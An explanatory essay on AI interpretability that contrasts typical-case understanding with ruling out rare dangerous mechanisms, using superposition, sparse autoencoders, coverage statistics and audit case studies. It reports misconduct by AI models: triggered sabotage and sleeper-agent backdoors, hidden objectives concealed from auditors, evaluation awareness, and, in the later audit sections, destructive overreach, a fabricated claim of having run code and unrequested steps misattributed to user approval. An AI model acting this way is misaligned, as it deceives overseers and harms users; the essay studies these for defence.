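# Typical-case understanding and ruling out rare dangerous mechanisms in AI interpretability

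## Features, circuits and two kinds of claim about a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network computes between input and output, and which of its parts do the computing. Its most ambitious programme is mechanistic interpretability, which Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, describe as the attempt to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode. Interpretability is needed because nobody writes the steps by which a language model answers a question. A training procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the outputs are good. Engineers can inspect every weight afterwards, but the weights aren't labelled with what they do.

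Researchers use interpretability to debug models by finding out why a model does something unwanted and stopping it. They also hope to use it for assurance, which means arguing that a model contains nothing that would do serious harm in circumstances nobody has tried. Researchers can debug a model while understanding only a small part of it, but assurance seems to require understanding nearly all of it. For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand models fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

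### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in terms of a running total. The model first looks up each token in a table and gets a list of numbers. This list is the starting value of the total, which is called the token's residual stream. Each layer of the network computes something from the stream's current contents and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a final step converts the total into scores for the next token. At any depth, the stream is just the original list plus everything the layers so far have added, and one layer can affect another only through the stream.

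Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, so a fact about a name early in a sentence can reach the position where the model produces the next word. MLP layers consist of neurons and process each token separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, which in the simplest case replaces negative values with zero. The neuron then adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the stream, scaled by that function's output.

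An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes for a particular input. Because weights are fixed after training while activations change with every token, a mechanism can remain in the weights for years and appear in the activations only when an input triggers it.

Many more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions (separate numbers). The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

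### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input or of the model's reasoning that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. The numbers in an activation can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The network represents a feature this way by moving the point in a particular direction, and it moves the point farther when the feature is more strongly present. In some older word models, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen", which suggests that gender has its own direction.

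Sometimes a feature corresponds to a single neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. It also describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to unrelated things like this are called polysemantic. They make a network's connections hard to interpret, because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each links 25 pairs of meanings.

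One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A minimal example has three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions. Each feature has an arrow from the centre of an equilateral triangle to a different corner. The network stores a feature by moving a point from the centre along that feature's arrow. It reads the feature back by measuring how far the point lies along the arrow and replacing negative readings with zero, as a simple neuron does.

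| Features present | Raw readings for A, B, C | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature occurs alone, the network recovers it perfectly. When two occur together, it recovers each at half strength, and when three occur together, they cancel out. So the scheme works well if features rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements on their own. Given two dimensions and five features of unequal importance, all present most of the time, a network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When the five features were equally important and each was present 5% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a regular pentagon.

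When one of the five features was made rarer than the others, the other four spread into its space, and past a certain point the network stopped representing the rare feature. In this toy setting, rarity makes features easier to pack together, but the network may not represent a feature that is rare enough.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks, and the question is still disputed. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field, Cammarata included, misread the classic evidence for superposition, such as the cat-and-car neuron. The definition of a feature is also unsettled, so it is somewhat unclear what belongs on a complete list of a model's features. Bereska and Gavves require that a feature cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, while Elhage, Hume and colleagues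 considered three working definitions and declined to commit to any of them.

If features do overlap, researchers need a way to separate them, and they usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that learns to rebuild each of the first network's activations as a sum of just a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. In the example of three arrows on a sheet of paper, a successful SAE would recover the arrows from many stored points. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. To label a latent, researchers read the passages of text on which it is most active and look for what they share. A latent is only a candidate for a feature, since it may mix several features or capture part of one. The rebuilt activation also differs somewhat from the original. Even so, researchers hoping to list every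 feature in a model have relied largely on SAEs.

### Circuits

A circuit is a set of features or neurons, with the connections among them, that together carry out a computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced several circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that replaces the model's MLP neurons with 30 million learned features.

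One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers then intervened in the original model to check that it worked this way, and not just their replacement for it. The model named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and answered "Sacramento" when they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California. They also found a shortcut running alongside the two-step route, so the circuit they had confirmed was not the only one the model used for that prompt.

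In another of their cases, the model was completing an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and gave the year as 1995. It relied partly on a feature that it also uses in ordinary sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Here the 6 came from the volume number and the 9 from 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues swapped this feature for one that handles a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

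### Existence claims and ruling-out claims

Suppose a model often gives wrong dates, and a researcher claims that a particular circuit causes these errors. This is an existence claim. To test it, the researcher collects questions that the model gets wrong, traces a candidate circuit and suppresses it. If the wrong dates disappear and the model's other answers don't change, the result supports the claim. The support is stronger if activating the circuit makes the model fail on dates it used to get right. The researcher can do this without knowing what the rest of the model does. If a second circuit turns out to cause a few of the errors, the claim needs to be amended, but the first circuit still exists and still has the effect shown in the experiment.

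Work of this kind produces typical-case understanding, an explanation that holds for most of the inputs a model ordinarily receives but may fail on unusual ones. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases "existence proofs" and say that these capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This success rate and coverage can be enough for debugging.

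A different claim about the same model is that no circuit makes it sabotage code when a certain condition holds, such as a particular customer's name appearing in the files. This is a ruling-out claim, a claim that a model has no mechanism of a given dangerous kind that any input could trigger. It covers every part of the model and every possible input. Finding a thousand harmless circuits does not establish it, because the next one examined might cause sabotage, and a single such circuit would refute it.

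*A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, an essay on what interpretability would have to achieve for safety, distinguishes the question "what does attention head X do?" from the question "does X exist in the model anywhere?" It argues that safety depends mostly on questions of the second kind, because knowing that one part of a model is safe doesn't help much if another part is dangerous. Researchers who understand many individual parts well could still miss a dangerous mechanism, since it may lie in the parts nobody has understood or arise from the way well-understood parts interact.

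Finding a sabotage circuit shows that the model has one, but how much an empty search tells us depends on how likely it was to find such a circuit if one existed. If the search would find 90% of such circuits, finding nothing reduces the odds that one exists by 90%. If it would find only 10% of them, the odds fall by only 10%.

A modest statement about a single part of a model can also include a ruling-out claim. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that their curve neurons detect curves, including one based on a version of the circuit they rebuilt by hand, but conceded that these arguments did not exclude "some rare secondary case" in which the neurons respond to something else. The claim that the neurons detect curves is therefore well supported, but the arguments do not establish the universal claim that they never detect anything else.

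### Why a dangerous mechanism might be rare

A rare dangerous mechanism is internal computation that seldom runs but produces seriously harmful behaviour when it does. The dangerous mechanisms left in a released model are likely to be rare, because developers can find and remove the frequent ones during testing. If a model sabotaged one program in ten, for example, its developers would notice within hours and retrain it.

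Experiments also provide evidence that such mechanisms can exist and last. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the input and then to do harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts one example, in which a model inserted exploitable bugs into code. The behaviour outlasted standard safety training, and according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour. Because the researchers deliberately created the mechanism, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one.

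A failure can be rare by accident. Suppose a model writes faulty billing code whenever a contract starts on 29 February and uses an unusual calendar format. That combination seldom comes up, but nothing selected it for being hard to find. More testing helps in this case, provided the tests resemble real use. If the fault appears on one input in a million, a million random tests have about a 37% chance of missing it, and three million have about a 5% chance. The difficulty is running enough tests, because even a fault this rare will occur about a thousand times in a service that handles a billion requests.

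A trigger that is absent from all test data is a different problem, because ten times as many tests of the same sort will still not include it. Someone may have arranged this on purpose. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* describes an attacker who wants a model to behave as usual in most cases but differently on a secret trigger, such as a password, that only the attacker knows. It might also happen without an attacker. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* considers a model that behaves well during training only to get through it, and notes that such a model could misbehave only in situations that are very hard for testers to simulate.

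Interpretability has an advantage over testing here. The weights of the sabotage circuit are in the model even if the customer's name never appears, so a researcher could in principle find the circuit without guessing the name. Sparse autoencoders do not automatically share this advantage, because they learn from activations recorded while the model processes text. If the trigger never occurs in that text, the autoencoder gets no example of the circuit running.

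## How much of a model each kind of claim must cover

A coverage figure means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. A circuit that accounts for 90% of a model's wrong dates may make up a millionth of its network. The share of failures explained matters for debugging, but ruling out a dangerous mechanism depends on how much of the whole model has been explained. The scores researchers usually report hardly change when an explanation omits a rare mechanism.

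### What an unexplained tenth costs in debugging

Suppose a model answers a million questions about dates and gets 10,000 of them wrong. A researcher finds a circuit that seems responsible, picks 100 of the failed questions at random and runs them again with the circuit suppressed. The model now gets 90 right. The researcher can be 95% confident that suppressing the circuit fixes between 83% and 94% of the errors. Suppressing it on all 10,000 failed questions should therefore leave between about 600 and 1,700 errors.

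Suppression may also break correct answers. The feature that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found contributing to a citation date also does ordinary addition, so removing it would probably damage the model's arithmetic. The researcher can measure this damage by running ordinary questions with and without the circuit. If the fix removes 9,000 wrong answers and spoils 500 right ones, it is probably worth making, even if nobody knows what else the circuit does.

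The unexplained tenth leaves about 1,000 errors. These are wrong dates like the others, and each does about as much harm, so together they do about a tenth of the original damage. Because they keep occurring, the researcher can collect them and look for a second circuit. If that circuit accounts for nine-tenths of them, about 100 errors remain. At some point, the remaining errors do too little harm to justify another round of research.

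The researcher can act on a partial explanation like this because the intervention confirmed it. Olah warned in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that without such confirmation, it is easy to find evidence for a plausible but mistaken story about a network. For example, an image classifier that recognises dogs' heads has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in earlier layers. Someone who searches those layers for a combination of activations that predicts a dog's head will find one, even though the network has not yet computed whether a dog's head is present.

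In 2026 Anthropic tested whether the output of its interpretability tools helped an AI agent judge claims that some feature of a prompt causes a behaviour. The output nearly always described the feature and the behaviour but almost never the causal link between them, and it sometimes misled the agent. Suppressing a circuit and counting the resulting errors tests the causal link directly.

A diagnosis can be useful even if it covers very little of the model. Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described a case on the 80,000 Hours podcast in which a model seemed to be acting to preserve itself. His team investigated and found that the model was "just really confused". This finding was useful because a developer would respond to confusion quite differently than to self-preservation.

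Even a well-supported explanation can fail on particular inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits, each for a narrow task. The first identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something, the second completes a range of years with a later year, and the third fills in argument names in a function's documentation. For each input, they ran the circuit with the rest of the network's activations taken from a different input, and measured how far the resulting probabilities were from the full model's. They then looked at the worst inputs instead of the average, and found that the first and third circuits failed to match the full model on some ordinary examples of their tasks. A developer fixing a common fault can tolerate such exceptions, but a claim to have ruled out a dangerous mechanism has to cover them,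 because the mechanism might be one of the exceptions.

### A mechanism too rare to affect the score

Suppose a model has a sabotage mechanism that is active on one token in 100 million. The mechanism would run 10,000 times a day in a service that processes a trillion tokens daily. Researchers have trained a sparse autoencoder on the model and want to know from the autoencoder's score whether it has captured the mechanism.

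Researchers usually score a reconstruction of a model's activations by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). They take the mean squared distance between each activation and its reconstruction, across the tokens in a dataset, and divide it by the total variance, which is the mean squared distance between each activation and the average activation. An FVU of 0.0001 would mean that the reconstruction explains 99.99% of the variance, which is far better than autoencoders achieve on large language models.

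Let V be the total variance, and suppose that the mechanism, when active, contributes a squared distance of V, as much as an ordinary token has in all. It does this on only 10⁻⁸ of tokens, so its share of the total variance is

10⁻⁸ × V / V = 10⁻⁸.

The reconstruction leaves 10⁻⁴ unexplained, which is ten thousand times the mechanism's contribution of 10⁻⁸. If two autoencoders differed only in that one captured the mechanism perfectly and the other missed it entirely, their scores would be 99.990001% and 99.990000%, so nobody could tell them apart from a score of 99.99%.

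The assumption about V is generous, because a sabotage mechanism would probably produce only part of the activation on the tokens where it runs. To contribute as much variance as the reconstruction leaves unexplained, the mechanism would have to move the activation 100 times as far as usual.

In principle, a reconstruction that explained more than 99.999999% of the variance would have to include at least part of the mechanism. But researchers would need to measure this on text that includes tokens on which the mechanism runs. A dataset of 10 million tokens has about a 90% chance of containing none, and in that case even a perfect reconstruction of the dataset is no evidence about the mechanism.

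Scores based on a model's predictions can also barely change when a rare mechanism is left out. A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token, typically about 2 or 3 units for ordinary text. If leaving out a mechanism adds 10 units of loss on one token in 100 million, the average rises by one ten-millionth of a unit.

Researchers discuss standards much lower than eight nines. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is a debate about what the field could offer without explaining 99% of a model's performance. In the comments, John Wentworth called 99% a reasonable everyday standard, but thought that some cases might need "many nines". Rohin Shah replied that circuit research does not reach 99% even on single behaviours, at least when the explanations involve only a small part of the network. Explaining 99% of the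 variance would leave room for a million mechanisms the size of the sabotage one.

An average can also hide errors that cancel out. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by replacing the activations it treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs, then measuring how much of the model's performance remains. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes trials on artificial examples where the right explanation was known in advance. Some wrong explanations passed because the replacements improved predictions on some inputs and worsened them on others. For example, if the loss rises from 1 to 2 on half the inputs and falls from 3 to 2 on the other half, the average stays at 2, and the explanation gets a perfect score despite being wrong about every input.

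### What a million clean tests establish

Testers who look only at a model's outputs face a similar limit. As with the billing fault, the chance of missing a fault depends on how common it is, so a tester whose tests all pass can estimate the highest failure rate that is still plausible.

Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That probability drops to 5% when pn is about 3 (ln 20 ≈ 2.996). If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. So after n tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

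After a million clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million. At that rate, a model would fail about 3,000 times in a billion queries. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests don't show that. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take 3 billion clean tests.

This bound assumes that the tester recognises every failure, but sabotaged code may look like an ordinary mistake. If the tester notices only one failure in ten, the bound rises to 30 in a million, or 30,000 failures in a billion queries.

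The bound also holds only for the distribution of inputs that the tester sampled. If some kinds of input are up to 100 times as common in use as they were in testing, the failure rate in use could be as high as 300 in a million. The tests give no bound for inputs that could not have appeared in them, such as files that contain the one customer's name that triggers sabotage. Someone who knows a secret password can also put it in every query, however rare it is in ordinary traffic. Researchers have methods for estimating very small probabilities with fewer samples, but these also start from a chosen distribution of inputs.

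### Frequency and harm

Variance scores and failure rates both weight a mechanism by how often it runs. Risk depends on frequency multiplied by harm. The two can come apart completely, as in this invented example of a model that gives a billion responses:

| Mechanism | Times it runs | Harm each time | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates | 10,000,000 | $1 | $10 million |
| Faulty billing code | 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |
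| Sabotage | 10 | $100 million | $1 billion |

A researcher who explains only the wrong dates has covered 99.99% of the times any of these mechanisms runs, but only about 1% of the expected harm.

Suppose unexplained mechanisms run on a fraction ε of responses, and the worst of them does harm H each time. Then the expected harm per response is at most ε × H. In debugging, H is small and similar for every error, so halving ε roughly halves the damage. But if ε is one in 10,000 and H is $100 million, the bound is $10,000 per response, which is too high to be reassuring. To make the bound useful, researchers would have to shrink ε by many orders of magnitude, or developers would have to limit the damage any one response can do.

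Olah contrasts the claims people want for safety, such as "a model will never lie", with machine learning's usual claims about expected values over a distribution. Olah thinks the problem may be slightly easier than it looks, since perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, but finds it very unclear how to formalize that idea.

A ruling-out claim might need less coverage than this suggests, because an auditor looking for deception may need to understand only the circuits that carry it out, which could be a tiny part of the network. But the auditor would also have to know that no other circuits were deceptive, which is itself a ruling-out claim.

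Deception might also require coordination across much of the network, in which case anyone who understood the main circuits would notice it. This may be true of elaborate, long-running schemes. It is less convincing for sabotage set off by a trigger, because the mechanism may need to do little more than recognise the trigger and activate abilities that the model has for good reasons. For example, a model that can find security flaws in code could use the same knowledge to insert them.

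A better argument is that training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, so there is little pressure to form a mechanism that affects one token in 100 million. An explanation of nearly all the loss might then cover nearly everything that training produced. The toy networks in which a sufficiently rare feature disappeared give this some support. However, the argument fails if a mechanism's trigger was common during training and became rare later. Someone who poisons the training data can arrange this, and Hubinger and colleagues did so when they trained their sleeper agents on examples containing the trigger.

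### Running only the part that researchers understand

If researchers can't find out what is in the unexplained part of a model, they might try to do without it. In a May 2025 essay arguing that interpretability is unlikely to provide highly reliable safeguards, Nanda asked how much of a model one would need to understand to prove that it contains no deception circuits, and whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough. One commenter replied that anyone who understood 99.9% could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where a deception circuit might be. Ideally, the understood part would be capable enough to automate research. It could also serve as a trusted overseer while researchers worked to understand the rest.

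Running an autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original model turns the variance problem into an advantage. If the autoencoder misses the sabotage mechanism, researchers who study the reconstruction get a false picture of the original model, but running the reconstruction instead removes the mechanism, even if they never knew about it.

One of Nanda's opponents in the 2023 dialogue agreed in principle, but replied that existing explanations capture only roughly 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models they describe. These figures come partly from causal scrubbing, which its developers applied to explanations of how a small model continues repeated text and how a small network checks whether brackets balance. The developers later became unsure what such percentages mean.

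For example, one explanation of the bracket network scored 72%, with a loss of 1.22. Because 26% of the test sequences were balanced, a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% probability of balance would have had a loss of only 0.57. The explanation could still score 72% because 0% on the scale was set by a network that gives confident answers unrelated to the input, and whose loss is much higher than 1.22. The explanation's developers had reasons to think it was meaningful, but nobody would want to run it in place of the network.

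Sparse autoencoders preserve more of a model's abilities but still lose a considerable share. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, estimated the loss for the best result reported at the time, which came from an autoencoder with 16 million latents that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. By his estimate, it reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

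If researchers did reach 99.9%, the missing 0.1% would probably be mostly things the model seldom uses, such as obscure facts and skills for unusual problems. This gap would matter for automated research, where much of the work involves unusual problems. The missing part might also include safeguards, since a circuit that makes the model refuse a certain dangerous request may run as rarely as a sabotage circuit, and removing it would hardly change average performance.

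A dangerous mechanism could also go unnoticed in the 99.9%. A further reply under Nanda's essay warned that reconstructions could "smuggle in lots of things", partly through the exact values of the latents. Suppose researchers have labelled a latent "legal contracts", and its strength on contracts varies between 5 and 10. The label explains only that the latent is active, but the reconstruction also passes on its exact strength, and later layers can respond to the difference between 6.2 and 6.3. If that difference records whether a certain customer's name appears, the researchers will see the same label either way. A sabotage mechanism may need only one unexplained bit, and a hundred active latents with three such bits each would pass on 300.

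The reply also pointed out that latents may not mean quite what researchers think. Bushnaq had given an example in the comments on the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues. Imagine a model that draws animals. Its first thirty layers turn a request into fifty numbers for properties such as size, furriness and tail length, and the next thirty draw whatever those numbers describe. An autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", because those combinations occur in the data. But the later layers draw from the fifty numbers and don't use the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the numbers by hand, the model could draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. A researcher could use the animal latents to rebuild every recorded activation and still be wrong about what the model can draw.

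This example may exaggerate the problem for language models. The commenter nostalgebraist replied that a language model can do a huge number of tasks but does roughly one at a time. An autoencoder could therefore separate the tasks usefully, even if the model handles each one with a dense set of variables like the fifty numbers.

Some evidence also suggests that autoencoders find more than patterns in the text. Sam Marks and collaborators trained autoencoders on a small language model, then on the same model with randomised weights. With random weights, most latents had no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded only to particular tokens. The latents from the trained model looked much better, so they seem to reflect something the model had learned. The experiment doesn't show that the model computes with these latents in the way their labels suggest.

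Even accurate labels might not be enough. Understanding 99.9% of a model would probably mean understanding a very long list of small heuristics. The same reply raised the worry that harm could emerge from combining parts that each make sense. One circuit might recognise a customer's name so the model can address them correctly, and another might recall what a security flaw looks like so the model can fix it. A connection from the first circuit to the second could produce sabotage.

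Researchers could close some of these gaps by requiring the replacement model to pass on only what the labels state. For example, it might pass on that a text is a contract, but not the exact strength of the latent. This would remove the hidden signal about the customer's name, but also any legitimate information in the exact strengths, so the model would perform worse. The reply's author accepted that the proposal might be sound under a stricter definition of understanding, but was mainly concerned about whether anyone could achieve that much understanding in practice.

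## What partial understanding has delivered

Researchers have found real problems in large language models while understanding very little of them. Auditors have uncovered an objective that other researchers had hidden in a model, and OpenAI traced a model's shift towards malicious answers back to a handful of latents. In each case the researchers had something to start from, such as odd behaviour, readable training data or an unaffected copy of the model. Someone trying to rule out a rare dangerous mechanism may have none of these.

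### A blind auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective it would not disclose. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective or how it had been trained.

The objective involved reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes for higher scores. Marks and colleagues made up 52 such mistakes, including overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on synthetic documents that described these mistakes as fact, and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also began to exploit mistakes that had appeared only in the documents. It had apparently learned a general aim, to do whatever it believed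 reward models score highly. Further training taught it to conceal this aim when questioned.

The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

The winning teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to elicit the hidden objective, and searches of the training data. An auditor with an autoencoder could note which latents were active when the model behaved oddly, then look up the training passages that activated the same latents. Some of those passages came from the synthetic documents about reward models, which largely revealed the objective. But an auditor could also find these documents by searching the training data for suspicious text. So the game shows that an autoencoder can lead auditors to a hidden objective, but not that they needed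 the autoencoder to find it. The losing team's failure doesn't show this either, because that team lacked the training data as well as the weights.

The objective was also fairly easy to detect. It affected answers to ordinary requests, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, so auditors could see its effects without guessing a trigger. It also came from text they could read. A mechanism triggered only by one customer's name would not show up in ordinary answers. All four teams examined the same model, so the game tested only one hidden objective, however many teams succeeded.

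### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI's best-known result of this kind began with a problem that anyone could see in the model's answers. Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on bad advice has the same effect. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, then asked it for quick ways to make money. Its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

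To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They gave the model 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, both before and after the extra training, and measured how much each latent's average activation had risen. This gave them 1,000 candidate latents.

A latent's activation might rise without causing misalignment, so the researchers tested each candidate by adding its direction to the original model's activations and checking whether the answers became malicious, while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. Of the ten latents with the strongest effects, they labelled the most powerful "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. It was active in every emergently misaligned model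 they examined.

This is strong evidence for an existence claim, since the intervention worked in both directions and across models. The latent may also be useful as an early warning, because its activation sometimes rose before the ordinary evaluation detected any misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues also restored a model that had become misaligned through insecure code, but they did so by training it on 200 benign examples, which a developer could have done without an autoencoder.

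The researchers could ignore nearly all of the 2.1 million latents because they had two copies of one model with a known difference in training, and prompts that reliably produced the fault. A sabotage mechanism with a secret trigger would have ranked far below the top 1,000 unless one of the 44 prompts happened to contain the trigger.

A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), uses a similar comparison to trace the misalignment back to training data. It cancels out changes that come only from the subject matter of the training examples and ranks the remaining features. The researchers then choose among these by hand, favouring features whose descriptions mention, for example, jailbreaks, toxic content or manipulative language. This is reasonable for explaining a known fault, but it would probably miss a harmful feature with an innocent description.

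### Audits before release

Developers now use internal features to check models before release, mainly because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which describes the model's pre-release tests, reports that researchers suppressed internal representations related to being tested. Some of these interventions made misaligned behaviour more frequent, which the original test transcripts alone could not have shown.

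For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic monitored internal activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning and studied features for "transgressive action". Earlier versions of the model had taken reckless steps to finish tasks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the interpretability tools detected features related to concealment and strategic manipulation. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal state indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. The model was therefore apparently not confused, unlike in the case Nanda's team investigated.

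Anthropic's more recent audits rely on a tool that describes activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked its case studies with independent methods. They used the tool in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

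Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a larger exercise. An AI investigator read transcripts alongside these descriptions, looking for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote or did. In one session, the model wrote two new versions of the computer opponent for a browser game. It reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. The descriptions at that point in the text described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

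A careful reader could have caught the false report from the transcript, because the session included no tool for running code. The internal evidence also indicated that the model was not simply confused about what it had done. The investigator also found cases where the model left out a caveat it considered important, and others where it took a consequential step nobody had requested while representing the user as having approved it. Sometimes the model reasoned at length about whether to do something harmful, even though the descriptions suggested it had already decided.

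Anthropic judged these patterns consistent with earlier models and found that none indicated significant misalignment. In its account of the exercise, it mentions no change to the model in response. The transcripts came mostly from an early snapshot, and Anthropic chose them because its behavioural monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. The investigator could therefore explain suspicious behaviour, but had little chance of finding a mechanism that had not yet produced any.

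By November, Anthropic was scoring the transcripts of its general behavioural audit in a similar way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness on 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score that high means that the investigator connected the model's internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices would have differed without that awareness. If awareness made the model more cautious, the audit makes it look safer than it is, but a model that thinks a scenario isn't real might also be more reckless in a test than in use. Suppressing the model's representation of being tested and running the same scenarios again, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, would help to distinguish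 these effects.

### Where simpler tools did better

These successes are weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders because simpler tools can match them. The usual competitor is a linear probe, a classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. To train a probe, researchers label examples by whether they have the property, then find the direction in activation space that best separates the two groups. They can also build a probe from a few of an autoencoder's latents.

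In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two recognised harmful intent in a user's prompt. They expected that a few clean latents would not reflect accidental patterns in the training examples, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts. To make the task hard, they included harmful prompts that contained jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get round a model's refusals, and harmless prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. For the final test, they used different datasets and jailbreaks that the probes had not been trained on.

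The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder latent could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it performed distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Further training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Some information about harmful intent was therefore in the difference between the activations and their reconstructions, even though a simple probe could read it from the original activations. An auditor who studied only the latents would have been less able to detect harmful intent, which matters a great deal for safety.

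The autoencoder did help the team discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets, so they could clean up the data. But the main result and similar findings elsewhere led the team to make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then uses it on new examples. Adding autoencoder probes to the options slightly lowered average performance under normal conditions. The probes were picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, but didn't do well enough on new examples to justify the choice.

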